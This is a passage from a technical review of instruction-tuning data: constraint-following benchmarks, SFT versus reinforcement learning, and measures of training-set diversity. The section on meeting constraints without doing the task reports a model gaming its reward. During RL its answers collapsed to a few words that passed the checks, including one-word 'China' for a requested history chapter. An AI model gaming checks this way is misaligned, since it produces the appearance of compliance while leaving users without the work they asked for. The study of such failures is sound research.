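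| Llama-3.1-8B, WizardLM | about 53 | 51.2 | 49.1 to 52.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 32.8 to 35.2 |
| Mistral-7B, WizardLM | 50.9 | 48.4 | 47.8 to 48.5 |

The table can't establish the paper's explanation that coverage matters more here than quality, because the full sets differ from the selected ones in size as well as coverage. Every model trained for three passes over its data in batches of 64. With Alpaca's 52,000 examples, that means about 2,400 updates for the full set and 240 for a tenth of it. The extra updates alone might account for the full set's lead. The IFEval comparison lacks a random tenth, which would help show whether selection did any harm, and a run with an equal number of updates, which would test the effect of longer training.

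The same table gives some support to the paper's view. Llama scored higher on IFEval after training on a tenth of WizardLM, at most about 7,000 examples, than after training on all of Alpaca-GPT4 (51.2 vs. 48.8). The gap was larger for Mistral (48.4 vs. 41.7). So size and practice can't be the whole explanation. WizardLM's instructions are simple ones that a model rewrote to be more demanding, which probably added constraints. A small sample of such data may cover more kinds of requirement than a large set of plain requests.

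None of the five selection methods measured compliance. They selected examples that were difficult, complex or useful as demonstrations, or that a model rated highly. The result is a reason not to discard most of a training set by those criteria, but it is weak evidence about the effect of removing only the responses that break their instructions, which would leave most of the examples in many sets.

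### New types of constraint

Coverage matters partly because a model can learn the constraint types in its training set without getting much better at others, as the drop in scores from IFEval to IFBench suggests. AutoIF shows a milder version of this. After SFT on the GPT-4 data, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B further with DPO on pairs labelled by test programs. Its IFEval score rose from 52.9% to 59.3%, while its FollowBench score fell from 55.1% to 54.4%. The extra training helped with constraints that code can check but did not help with open-ended ones. The team searched its training data for rephrased IFEval prompts and found almost none, but that search would not catch a new prompt with a familiar type of constraint.

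Models can learn to follow types of constraint they weren't trained on if the training set is varied enough. Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, also wrote 29 more constraint types for training, released as IFTrain. They found that models did better on unseen types after training on a wider range of types and on several constraints per instruction. *LIFT* (October 2026) reports a separate training run on IFTrain that raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 16 points on IFBench, to 43.0%, and by 5.2 points on IFEval. The model had evidently learned something more general than a list of constraints. Both experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how well SFT would teach this skill.

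### Meeting the constraints without doing the task

In the same training run, the model's responses also became far too short. IFTrain's reward depends only on whether a response passes the constraint checks, and short answers pass easily. The median length of responses to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and received a high reward. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received full marks.

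*LIFT* offers another training set, LIFT-Train, in which the model's task is to write documents on a given topic. Most of its constraints apply to one section of the document, and many concern content, such as explaining how a championship began. An LLM judge scores the content constraints, so a response that ignores the topic gets a very low score. The table compares reinforcement learning on the two sets. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are outside benchmarks that also test constraints code can't check.

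| Score of Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own benchmark | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train kept responses long, with a median between 389 and 534 words, and no response under 30 words earned a high reward. A version with short, IFEval-style prompts also avoided the collapse, which makes it more likely that the content constraints were responsible rather than the document format. But the gains outside LIFT's own benchmark are under one point on three tests and just over one point on IFEval. LIFT-Train prevented the damage, but it is hard to argue that it made the model much better at following instructions in general.

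Only part of this applies to SFT. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many responses and training reinforces whatever scores well, so it can find a trick that nobody would have put in a training set. In SFT, the model imitates responses that already exist, and a competent teacher model asked for a chapter of history will rarely reply with one word. The risk returns when developers sample many responses and keep those that pass a program's checks, because such a filter selects for the same shortcuts as the reward. It grows if they train the model on its own filtered responses and repeat the process.

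SFT experiments provide a little evidence. For *SciIF*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote university-level science problems with constraints that affect whether a solution is valid, such as stating assumptions or checking units. After SFT on this data, Qwen3-8B's average on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics rose from 63.3% to 67.0%. After SFT on IFEval data instead, it fell to 47.0%. This surprisingly large drop may have more to do with answer format than with lost knowledge. In one example, the IFEval-trained model estimated a force of about 10²⁰ newtons and then chose the option for 10⁹. The subject scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that each subject had roughly a hundred questions.

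### SFT or reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning has one clear advantage over SFT for teaching constraints, in that it penalizes violations. Suppose an instruction sets a limit of 300 words and the training response has 290. SFT makes each token of that response more probable, but it never marks a 310-word version as a failure, so the model has to infer the limit from the lengths of many different responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program rejects those that exceed the limit, and training makes them less probable.

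Su and colleagues provide a small test of both. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 910 problems with reference solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward weighted 70% toward meeting the constraints and 30% toward answering correctly. On 334 test problems, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 2.1% to 3.1% after fine-tuning and to 7.0% after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers went from 24.3% to 30.2% and then to 31.7%, although an appendix gives the last figure as 25.7%.

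SFT on solutions meant to satisfy every constraint improved correctness by about six percentage points but compliance by only one, or roughly three more problems out of 334. The model apparently improved more at the science than at stating its assumptions and checking its units. Harsh scoring may partly explain the small gain in compliance, since a response fails if either of two judges finds the evidence for any one constraint missing.

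These figures don't show that reinforcement learning works better than SFT, because it started from the fine-tuned model and added to the total amount of training. More SFT might have helped too. Guo and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning after SFT on RECAST, and it added 1.1 and 0.6 points on IFEval and 4.7 and 3.6 on FollowBench. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model and give them the same instructions and computing budget.

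Su and colleagues also compared the two models' results on IFEval, where the final model passed 450 prompts and the original passed 435. The final model passed 48 prompts that the original had failed, so it must also have failed 33 that the original had passed. Many of the improvements came from leaving out extra text. When asked for an advertisement entirely in JSON, a structured data format, the original model added an introduction, while the final model gave only the JSON. When asked for a blog post of under 300 words about a trip to Japan, the original ran well over the limit and the final model stayed within it.

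## How is semantic diversity measured?

Models seem to learn constraints better from training sets that contain many kinds of them, but developers need to quantify that variety to compare two sets. Most measures of semantic diversity start from embeddings, and the result depends a good deal on choices developers make before applying any formula.

### What to embed, and with which model

Developers can embed the instruction, the response or both. Embedding only the instructions measures the range of requests in a set but ignores the responses the model will learn to write. If every response were "I can't help with that", the set would score as well as one with the same instructions and proper answers. Embedding only the responses would reveal this repetition, but it would also make a set of yes-or-no questions look uniform even if the questions varied widely. Embedding both avoids these extremes,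 although the longer part may dominate the embedding.

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested eleven existing measures in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*. They embedded each example's instruction and response together by running the text through the model they were about to fine-tune and averaging its final-layer outputs over all the tokens. They cut each text at 256 tokens for this step, which shortened nearly every example because they had already removed most texts below that length. If an instruction contains a 250-token article to summarise, the embedding reflects almost nothing of the summary.

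The choice of embedding model can change which of two sets looks more diverse. Yang and colleagues measured the average distance between examples using embeddings from LLaMA-3-8B and then from Qwen2.5-7B. A random sample of their data pool scored 0.634 with LLaMA's embeddings and 0.230 with Qwen's, so scores from different models aren't comparable. Alpaca was more diverse than WizardLM with LLaMA's embeddings (0.605 against 0.578) but less diverse with Qwen's (0.189 against 0.211). These figures come from one sample of 10,000 examples per dataset, but an average over so many pairs should vary little from sample to sample.

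### Word-based measures

The simplest measures need no embeddings. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, averaged over the set:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{different words in text } i}{\text{all words in text } i}$$

The type-token ratio, the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number of tokens, measures how varied a text's vocabulary is. Long texts repeat more words, so Yang and colleagues computed the ratio on 30 random tokens from each example. Because this method doesn't compare examples with each other, it is nearly useless for judging a training set's diversity. When they built sets by repeating a single example 10,000 times, the average ratio was 0.887, slightly higher than the 0.870 for 10,000 random examples.

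ROUGE-L does compare texts. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and relates its length to the lengths of the texts. In its balanced form, for texts *a* and *b*,

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2 \times \text{length of longest shared sequence}}{\text{length of } a + \text{length of } b}$$

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) describe a widely copied filter based on ROUGE-L in *Self-Instruct*. They started with 175 handwritten tasks and repeatedly prompted GPT-3 to write more instructions by showing it eight examples, six handwritten and two it had generated earlier. Their program kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score with every existing instruction was below 0.7. This produced 52,445 instructions, and Alpaca's developers later used a version of the method. *SeRL* (2025) describes a filter with the same threshold.

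The filter detects repeated wording rather than repeated meaning. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" share five of their six words in order, so they score 10/12, or 0.83, and the filter would reject whichever came second. "Compose some verse on the ocean" shares only "the" with the first request and scores 0.17, so it would pass, even though the two requests mean nearly the same thing. ROUGE-L, like embeddings, barely separates a request for a 50-word summary from one for a 500-word summary, so the filter would keep only one of them.

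Choosing the threshold also requires judgment. According to *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), a threshold of 0.7 discards about half of the instructions a model generates, while 0.85 discards roughly 20%. Some of the data that a stricter threshold removes is useful.

### Distances between examples

With embeddings, the distance between examples *i* and *j* is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between them, written *d*ᵢⱼ below. It is 0 for identical texts and 1 for embeddings at right angles. Two common measures average these distances in different ways:

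$$\text{mean pairwise distance} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

$$\text{nearest-neighbour distance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\neq i} d_{ij}$$

The mean pairwise distance is the average distance between all pairs in the set. It is popular and easy to understand, but it gives high scores to sets that gather at the extremes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, illustrate this with 16 points in a unit square. Spreading the points evenly gives a mean distance of 0.71. Placing four points on each corner gives 0.91, the highest possible value, although only four distinct points remain and the middle is empty.

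The nearest-neighbour distance measures only how far each example is from the one most like it. Sets without near-copies score higher, but the score doesn't reflect how the examples are otherwise arranged. For example, 16 points that form eight well-separated pairs of duplicates score zero, while a set with 15 points in one corner and the last elsewhere scores above zero.

The two measures can rank real datasets in opposite orders. Yang and colleagues ranked the examples in their pool by total distance from all the others and took the 10,000 most distant. This set had a higher mean pairwise distance than a random sample (0.789 versus 0.634) but a lower nearest-neighbour distance (0.407 versus 0.606). The selected examples were far from most of the pool, but many of them were close to one another.

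### The Vendi score and the log-determinant

Two other measures start from a similarity matrix *K*, a table with one row and one column per example, where each entry is the similarity of two examples. With cosine similarity, every diagonal entry is 1 because each example is identical to itself.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the effective number of species from ecology. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, but if one species accounts for nearly every tree, the effective number is close to one. Ecologists compute it as the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares, where entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. Training examples don't come sorted into species, so the Vendi score replaces the shares with the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of *K*/*n*, which add up to 1 and describe how much of the set lies along each of several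 independent directions.

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

A set of *n* examples with nothing in common scores *n*, and a set of identical examples scores 1. The score is higher when the examples vary in many independent directions and the variation is spread evenly among them.

Vendi scores on real text are much lower than the number of examples. In *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025), sets of 10,000 synthetic maths problems scored between 22 and 25, partly because most maths problems resemble one another. The size of the embeddings also limits the score. Embeddings of 384 numbers have at most 384 independent directions, so with cosine similarity a set of any size can score at most 384.

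Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the score to a family of measures:

$$\text{Vendi}_q = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original score is the limit as the order *q* approaches 1, and lower orders give more weight to rare kinds of example. Yang and colleagues used a variant of order 0.5 and reported values of around 16 million for sets of 10,000 examples. Those values can be used to rank sets, but they aren't effective numbers.

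The log-determinant measures volume. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles span a square with an area of 1, and the area shrinks to zero as the arrows close up. The determinant of *K* is the square of the volume that all the embeddings span together, so it rewards sets in which every example adds a new direction. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, turned this into a score that they call the log-determinant distance:

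$$\text{LDD} = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{\det R}{\det K}$$

Here *R* is the similarity matrix of a reference set of *n* random directions, treated as maximally diverse. A smaller distance means a more diverse set. Dividing by *n* and comparing with a reference are both necessary because the log-determinant alone depends heavily on the size of the set, and multiplying every similarity by a constant changes it.

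With cosine similarity, the determinant of the similarity matrix is always zero when a set has more examples than there are numbers in each embedding, because at least one embedding must then be a weighted sum of the others. Wang, Shen and colleagues therefore used a similarity that falls as the straight-line distance between embeddings *x* and *y* grows, exp(−γ‖*x* − *y*‖²), where γ sets how quickly it falls. Other researchers keep cosine similarity and add a tiny constant to the matrix's diagonal.

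### What one duplicate does to each measure

Suppose a training set has four examples whose embeddings are all at right angles to one another. All six pairwise distances are 1, and *K* is the identity matrix. Its determinant is 1, and the four eigenvalues of *K*/4 are each 0.25, so the Vendi score is 4.

If the fourth example is replaced with a copy of the third, the distance between those two drops to 0. The other five distances stay at 1, so the mean distance is 5/6. The third and fourth examples now each have a nearest neighbour at distance 0, while the nearest neighbours of the first and second are still at distance 1. The eigenvalues become 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The last column of the table shows the results for a set of 100 such examples, one of which is a copy.

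| Measure | Four unrelated examples | Four, with one copy | 100, with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 1 | 0.83 | 0.9998 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Determinant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 4 | 2.83 | 98.6 |

The mean pairwise distance barely changes because a copy reduces only one pair's distance to zero, and a set of 100 has 4,950 pairs. The nearest-neighbour distance falls further because two of the *n* examples now have a distance of zero. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of *K*, so a single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the log-determinant distance infinite. The Vendi score treats the two copies as one example with double weight. It is a little below 3, the number of different examples, because the weights are no longer even.

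One duplicate among 100 examples is nearly harmless in training, since it has much the same effect as showing the model that example twice as often. The Vendi score reflects this best. A determinant of zero poorly describes a set with 99 different examples, although adding a constant to the diagonal reduces the problem in practice.

The mean pairwise distance also misses heavy duplication. Yang and colleagues built sets of 10,000 examples by repeating each of 100 different examples 100 times. The mean distance was 0.634, the same as for 10,000 random examples. The nearest-neighbour distance fell almost to zero, and the log-determinant was minus infinity. Both measures gave the same values when the set had 5,000 different examples, each repeated twice, so they detected the duplication but not its extent. The variant of the Vendi score did distinguish the two cases, and was about 20 times as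 high with 5,000 different examples as with 100.

The Vendi score can fall when a set becomes more diverse. Mironov and Prokhorenkova placed three points on a circle and moved one further from the other two, which should have increased diversity, but the score fell from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because the score treats opposite directions as related. Two embeddings that point in exactly opposite directions lie on one line, so they score 1, the same as two identical embeddings. Text embeddings seldom point in nearly opposite directions, so this probably matters little for training sets.

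Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a good diversity measure. It should rise whenever distances between examples rise, score a duplicate as worse than any new example, and never jump in response to a tiny change. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two that do, but both would take too long to compute on large sets to be practical.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one respect at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether 21 measures ranked the collections correctly. The average rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking, was 0.82 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the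 Vendi score. The mean pairwise distance did much worse, and they advise against using it. The log-determinant ranked simulated data perfectly by how far apart the groups were, but its correlation on real text was only 0.24.

The best measure overall, at 0.88, was one that is rare in work on SFT. Graph entropy converts each example's distances to the others into shares that add up to 1, takes the entropy of those shares, and sums the results:

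$$\text{graph entropy} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} f_{ij}\log f_{ij}, \qquad f_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_k d_{ik}}$$

It rewards sets in which each example is about equally far from all the others. The sum grows with the size of the set, so it can only compare sets of equal size. The test also has limits. About 18% of the sentences the researchers checked were unrelated to their assigned topic, single sentences are much shorter than most training examples, and ranking topics correctly doesn't show that a measure predicts training value.

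### How well a set represents its pool

The measures so far describe a set on its own. When developers choose a subset from a larger data pool, they may care more about whether the subset represents everything in the pool. Facility location, a name from the problem of placing warehouses near customers, finds the most similar selected example for each item in the pool and adds up those similarities:

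$$\text{FL}(S) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{pool}} \;\max_{i \,\in\, S}\; \text{sim}(i,j)$$

Some papers use the lowest distance instead of the highest similarity, in which case a lower total is better.

Say the pool has 90 recipe requests and 10 tax questions, with a similarity of 0.8 within each topic and 0.1 between topics. Choosing two recipe requests gives a total of 73.4, and choosing one of each gives 80.4. A second recipe request adds only 0.2 because the first is already similar to the others. If the pool had 99 recipe requests and one tax question, choosing the tax question instead of a second recipe request would raise the total by only 0.7. Facility location therefore favors selections that cover the pool's common topics, and leaving out a rare topic lowers the total only slightly.

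Cluster entropy rewards an even spread instead. A clustering algorithm first divides the pool into groups of similar examples, and *p*ₖ is the share of the selected set that falls in group *k*:

$$\text{cluster entropy} = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

If the recipe requests and tax questions formed two clusters, this measure would be highest for a subset with equal numbers of each, even though the pool has nine times as many recipe requests. Whether that is desirable depends on what users will ask. Some selection methods instead compare each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the pool.

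Yang and colleagues divided their pool into 1,000 clusters, so the highest possible entropy was 9.97 bits. A random sample reached 9.80, equivalent to an even spread over about 890 clusters. The set of the most distant examples reached only 6.52, equivalent to about 92 clusters, despite its high mean pairwise distance. Maximising distance would therefore have left most of the pool almost unrepresented.

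Both measures depend on the pool. If the pool contains only recipe requests, so will any subset, even one that represents the pool perfectly. Cluster entropy also depends on the number of clusters, and it can't distinguish different examples in the same cluster from copies of one example.

### Topic tags

Developers can also measure semantic diversity by having a language model label what each instruction is about and then counting the labels, instead of comparing embeddings. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this for 17 public SFT datasets in *#INSTAG*. Their method, InsTag, uses ChatGPT to tag every user query with the intentions behind it and to explain each tag. For example, a request to write part of a blog's software received tags including "web development", "JSON data format" and "error handling".

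ChatGPT had no fixed list to choose from, so it produced more than 100,000 different tags, many of them variants like "information request" and "request for information". Lu and colleagues dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Standardising capital letters and word endings reduced these to 7,157, and merging tags with similar embeddings left 6,587, which the paper reports as 6.6 thousand. They also combined tags that nearly always appeared together.

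They define the diversity of a dataset as the share of all tags that appear in it at least once:

$$\text{tag diversity} = \frac{\text{number of different tags in the set}}{\text{number of tags in the full list}}$$

They call a dataset's average number of tags per example its complexity. Tag diversity lets a developer see which topics are missing, which a low Vendi score does not show. But tag diversity counts each tag only once, so a set with one question about tax law and 5,999 about cooking gets as much credit for tax law as a set with 3,000 of each.

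GPT-4 checked 2,000 tagged queries and rated all the tags correct in 96.1% of them. It found that a tag kept the same meaning across different queries in 86.6% of cases. Three people reviewed a small sample and, by majority vote, found no errors, although they agreed only moderately with one another on whether tags were correct.

Lu and colleagues found that models improved when the training set was more diverse and more complex. To test diversity, they drew sets of 6,000 examples with an average of about five tags each, varied the share of tags each set covered, and fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on them. Scores on MT-Bench rose with coverage but changed little between 50% and 90%. The effect was small, with every score between about 5.6 and 5.9 on a ten-point scale.

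Complexity seems to have mattered more than tag coverage. A set of 6,000 examples that covered every tag and averaged 16.6 tags per example scored 6.44, compared with 5.76 for a random 6,000 and 6.21 for the full pool of 306,044. A set with full coverage but only five tags per example scored below 5.9, so most of the advantage over the random set probably came from complexity. Longer conversations have more tags, so the highest-scoring set may also have contained much more text, which would make the comparison with the random set less fair despite the equal number of examples.

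The maths and code datasets that Lu and colleagues tagged had low diversity because they focus on a narrow range of tasks. That result is accurate for topics, but tags don't capture differences in method. Two algebra problems with the same tags may require completely different methods.

### Diversity in gradients instead of meanings

Two texts can differ in meaning and still teach a model the same thing. A problem about two trains approaching each other and one about the weekly output of two bakeries may have quite different embeddings, but if both are solved by adding two rates and dividing, a model that has learned one probably has little left to learn from the other.

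Gradients offer a more direct way to compare what examples teach. The gradient of the loss on an example is a list with one number for every weight in the model, and it specifies how training on that example would change the weights. For a small training step on example *z*, which changes the weights from θ to θ′, the improvement on another example *z*′ is roughly proportional to the dot product of their gradients:

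$$L(z';\theta) - L(z';\theta') \;\propto\; \nabla L(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z';\theta)$$

If two examples' gradients point the same way, training on either example helps with the other, so having both adds little. If the gradients are at right angles, the model learns something from each example that it doesn't learn from the other. A developer can therefore replace the embeddings in the Vendi score or the log-determinant with gradients without changing the rest of the formula.

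Wang, Shen and colleagues computed gradients with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and used random projections, which roughly preserve distances, to compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers. They also scaled every gradient to the same length. When they chose 10,000 diverse examples from Alpaca, this scaling raised the average length of the trained model's answers from 34 to 104 tokens and its win rate on AlpacaEval from 8% to 26%. They had found in earlier experiments that methods based on unscaled gradients tended to pick examples with short responses.

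Across nine SFT datasets, the log-determinant distance had a correlation of −0.85 with the AlpacaEval win rate of models trained on each one. The correlation is negative because a smaller distance means more diversity. The same measure did not usefully predict the win rate when computed from LLaMA embeddings or from those of a dedicated embedding model.

The correlation is encouraging, but something other than diversity could explain part of it. There were only nine datasets, some had better teacher models or longer responses, and AlpacaEval did not yet correct for length. Choosing the 10,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses produced a win rate of 39%, well above the 26% for diverse gradients.

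Jung and colleagues ran a better-controlled study of a similar measure, G-Vendi. They compute the gradient *g*ᵢ of each example with a small model that has only half a billion parameters, scale it to length 1, and project it down to 1,024 numbers. G-Vendi is the Vendi score of the results:

$$\text{G-Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right), \qquad \lambda_i \text{ the eigenvalues of } K/n, \quad K_{ij} = g_i\cdot g_j$$

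They drew 300 training sets of fixed sizes from large pools of synthetic data. A single process generated all the examples for each task, so the sets should have differed much less in quality than public datasets do. For maths, the rank correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.90 for G-Vendi and 0.75 for the Vendi score of embeddings. For natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another, the correlations were closer, at 0.89 and 0.84.

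One of their experiments separates the meaning of maths problems from the method needed to solve them. A language model generated two sets of problems, using example problems to build on and personas to write for. One set used 10,000 example problems but only 100 personas, so its reasoning was varied but its range of topics was narrower. The other used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas, so the stories varied more than the mathematics. The table shows the results for samples of 10,000, with performance as a percentage of that of a model trained on the full pool.

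| Training set | Performance on unfamiliar benchmarks | G-Vendi | Vendi score of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| Varied personas | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

The embedding-based diversity score was higher for the dataset that trained the worse model, while G-Vendi ranked the two datasets correctly.

Gradient measures take more computation per example than embeddings, though using a small model keeps this manageable. They also depend on the model that supplies the gradients. On maths sets of 10,000 examples, G-Vendi's correlation with performance was 0.90 with an instruction-tuned model but 0.77 with the pretrained version of the same model. Both of Jung and colleagues' tasks involve reasoning with definite answers, so the advantage over embeddings may be smaller for letters or travel advice, where the topic is a larger part of what the model has to learn.

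### What embeddings miss

Diversity measures don't check whether responses are correct. If the answer about the first artificial ice rink gave the year as 1867 instead of 1876, its embedding would hardly change. An expert reviewed 200 of the examples that had passed Self-Instruct's overlap filter and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct and acceptable. Using gradients doesn't solve this problem, because a wrong answer to a familiar question is unexpected and may well produce an unusual gradient, which would raise the measured diversity. For similar reasons, Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score together with a measure of quality.

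Embeddings are also a poor measure of difficulty. A request for positive whole numbers that satisfy *x*² + *y*² = *z*² has easy answers, such as 3, 4 and 5. If the exponents are 3 instead, there are no answers, and proving that is far beyond most school courses. The two requests differ by three characters and would probably have very similar embeddings.

Small differences like this are common in maths and code. Changing "<" to "<=" can determine whether a program works, and a model may need to see both versions to learn why. Yang and colleagues point out that examples from these fields can be close in meaning and still carry a lot of unique information, so their measure, NovelSum, gives more weight to distances in crowded regions. A filter that removes near-duplicates at one fixed threshold could remove useful maths and code examples while leaving casual conversation untouched.

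Differences between languages are harder to interpret. Some embedding models place a French request close to its English translation because the two mean the same thing. With such a model, adding French translations of half the examples in an English training set would make the set look less diverse, even though a model trained on it might learn French. An embedding model that separates texts by language would have the opposite fault, counting every translation as new content. There is little evidence on which problem is worse in practice. Su, Wegmann and colleagues used only English sentences, and Yang and colleagues removed examples that were mostly in other languages.

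## Do more diverse training sets produce better models?

The effect of diversity is hard to test on real training sets, because a set with a wider range of topics usually also differs in its teacher model, response length and difficulty. The best-controlled experiments use an artificial task, in which researchers can count the different instructions and hold everything else fixed. Experiments on real instructions are more relevant to developers, but their results have more possible explanations.

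### Learning to rewrite strings

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained models to apply replacement rules to strings of letters. Each rule acts as an instruction. For example, given the rule "ee → o" and the string "cheese", the model should output "chose". The models used the GPT-2 architecture with only six layers and were not pretrained. Every training set contained one million examples, but the number of different rules varied, so a set with 100 rules would have 10,000 strings for each, and a set with 100,000 rules would have ten. The researchers then tested the models on 100,000 examples with rules that were not in the training set.

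Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, however many examples of each rule they saw. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always did, even with only a few examples per rule. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules. This is probably because a small network can memorise a few hundred rules and has to learn the general procedure only when there are too many to memorise.

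A large number of rules did not help if the rules were too alike. Zhang and colleagues restricted some training sets to rules with a particular pattern: repeated letters (aaabbb), repeated blocks (abcabc) or mirrored blocks (abccba). Models trained on one kind of pattern scored zero on less restricted rules, and so did models trained on both repeated letters and repeated blocks. Models trained on all three kinds could apply less restricted rules if the set had enough rules. Five hundred were too few, but 5,000 gave high accuracy.

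Real training sets contain many examples of some tasks and few of others. When the researchers made their sets similarly uneven, accuracy dropped steeply for models trained on 1,000 rules but barely dropped for those trained on 10,000 or more. Their follow-up paper, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), explains that the rarest rules in an uneven set hardly appear, so a set with 1,000 rules may in effect have fewer than 500.

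Variety in the strings mattered as well. In one experiment, the letters to be replaced could occur up to 20 times in a test string. Models trained on 500 rules got at most 7% of these examples right when the letters occurred the same number of times in every training string, and 62% when the training strings mixed five different counts. With 200 rules, accuracy was zero even with the mix.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama-2-7B, on a harder version of the task, in which it had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. Some instructions named a word that wasn't in the sentence, and the model then had to return the sentence unchanged. When the training set contained few different instructions, the model got only those cases right. With more instructions, it began to do the full task.

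The threshold of a few hundred instructions applies to this task and to a small network trained from scratch. Developers can't use it to estimate how many instructions a fine-tuning set needs, because a pretrained model has already learned a lot about following instructions, as the response-tuning experiments showed. For fine-tuning too, more examples of the same instructions are probably a poor substitute for different instructions.

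### Algebra, code and puzzles

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, ran an experiment closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Mistral-7B to apply algebraic rules, such as *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*), to parts of long expressions. With the total number of examples fixed at 50,000, models trained on more rules, with fewer examples of each, did better on rules they had never seen.

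They then replaced some examples in a coding set with general requests from Alpaca. The scores below are averages over two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and stricter versions of both.

| Training set for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20,000 coding examples | 64.2 |
| 19,000 coding, 1,000 general | 66.2 |
| 18,000 coding, 2,000 general | 67.1 |
| 16,000 coding, 4,000 general | 66.0 |
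| 15,000 coding, 5,000 general | 64.5 |
| 75,000 coding examples | 66.4 |

The best mixture outperformed a coding-only set almost four times its size, but most of the benefit disappeared when a quarter of the examples were general. The gain also came almost entirely from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. The model solved ten more of them, while its MBPP score fell slightly. The result is more convincing because a second model, CodeQwen-7B, improved on both benchmarks when general and reasoning examples made up a tenth of the set.

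For a general-purpose model, the benefit was much larger but mostly limited to instruction following, which IFEval measures. Mistral-7B scored 25.3% on IFEval after training on 20,000 examples of maths, code and logic. Replacing half of these with examples from OpenOrca, a broad collection of instructions, raised the score to 43.9%, while the average on the other benchmarks rose only from 47.3% to 49.0%. Adding more maths, code and logic didn't help, as the model scored 24.7% on IFEval with 80,000 such examples. However, general requests are more like IFEval's prompts than maths problems are, so the gain may come from similarity to the test as much as from diversity. The source of the added variety mattered too, since using Alpaca instead of OpenOrca gave an IFEval score of 36.4%.

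Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, ran a cleaner test with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on the correct moves, with instructions that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with these names but none in which the instructions gave the moves other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. It had learned to ignore the names in the instructions, since it succeeded 93% of the time when the instructions required numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words.

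Lin and colleagues then named the moves in each training example with four random words. Success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, while success with the original names fell slightly, to 91%. The Llama model improved by about as much. Because the instructions differed in only four words, their embeddings would probably be almost identical, and most measures of semantic diversity would barely increase despite the very large improvement.

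The varied names did not make the models better at Sokoban itself. On the hardest puzzles, which had a larger grid and a second box, Qwen's success rate fell from 19% to 9%, and Llama's rose from 8% to 12%. When the training responses also included written reasoning, the rates rose to 40% for Qwen and 30% for Llama.

### NovelSum and the older measures

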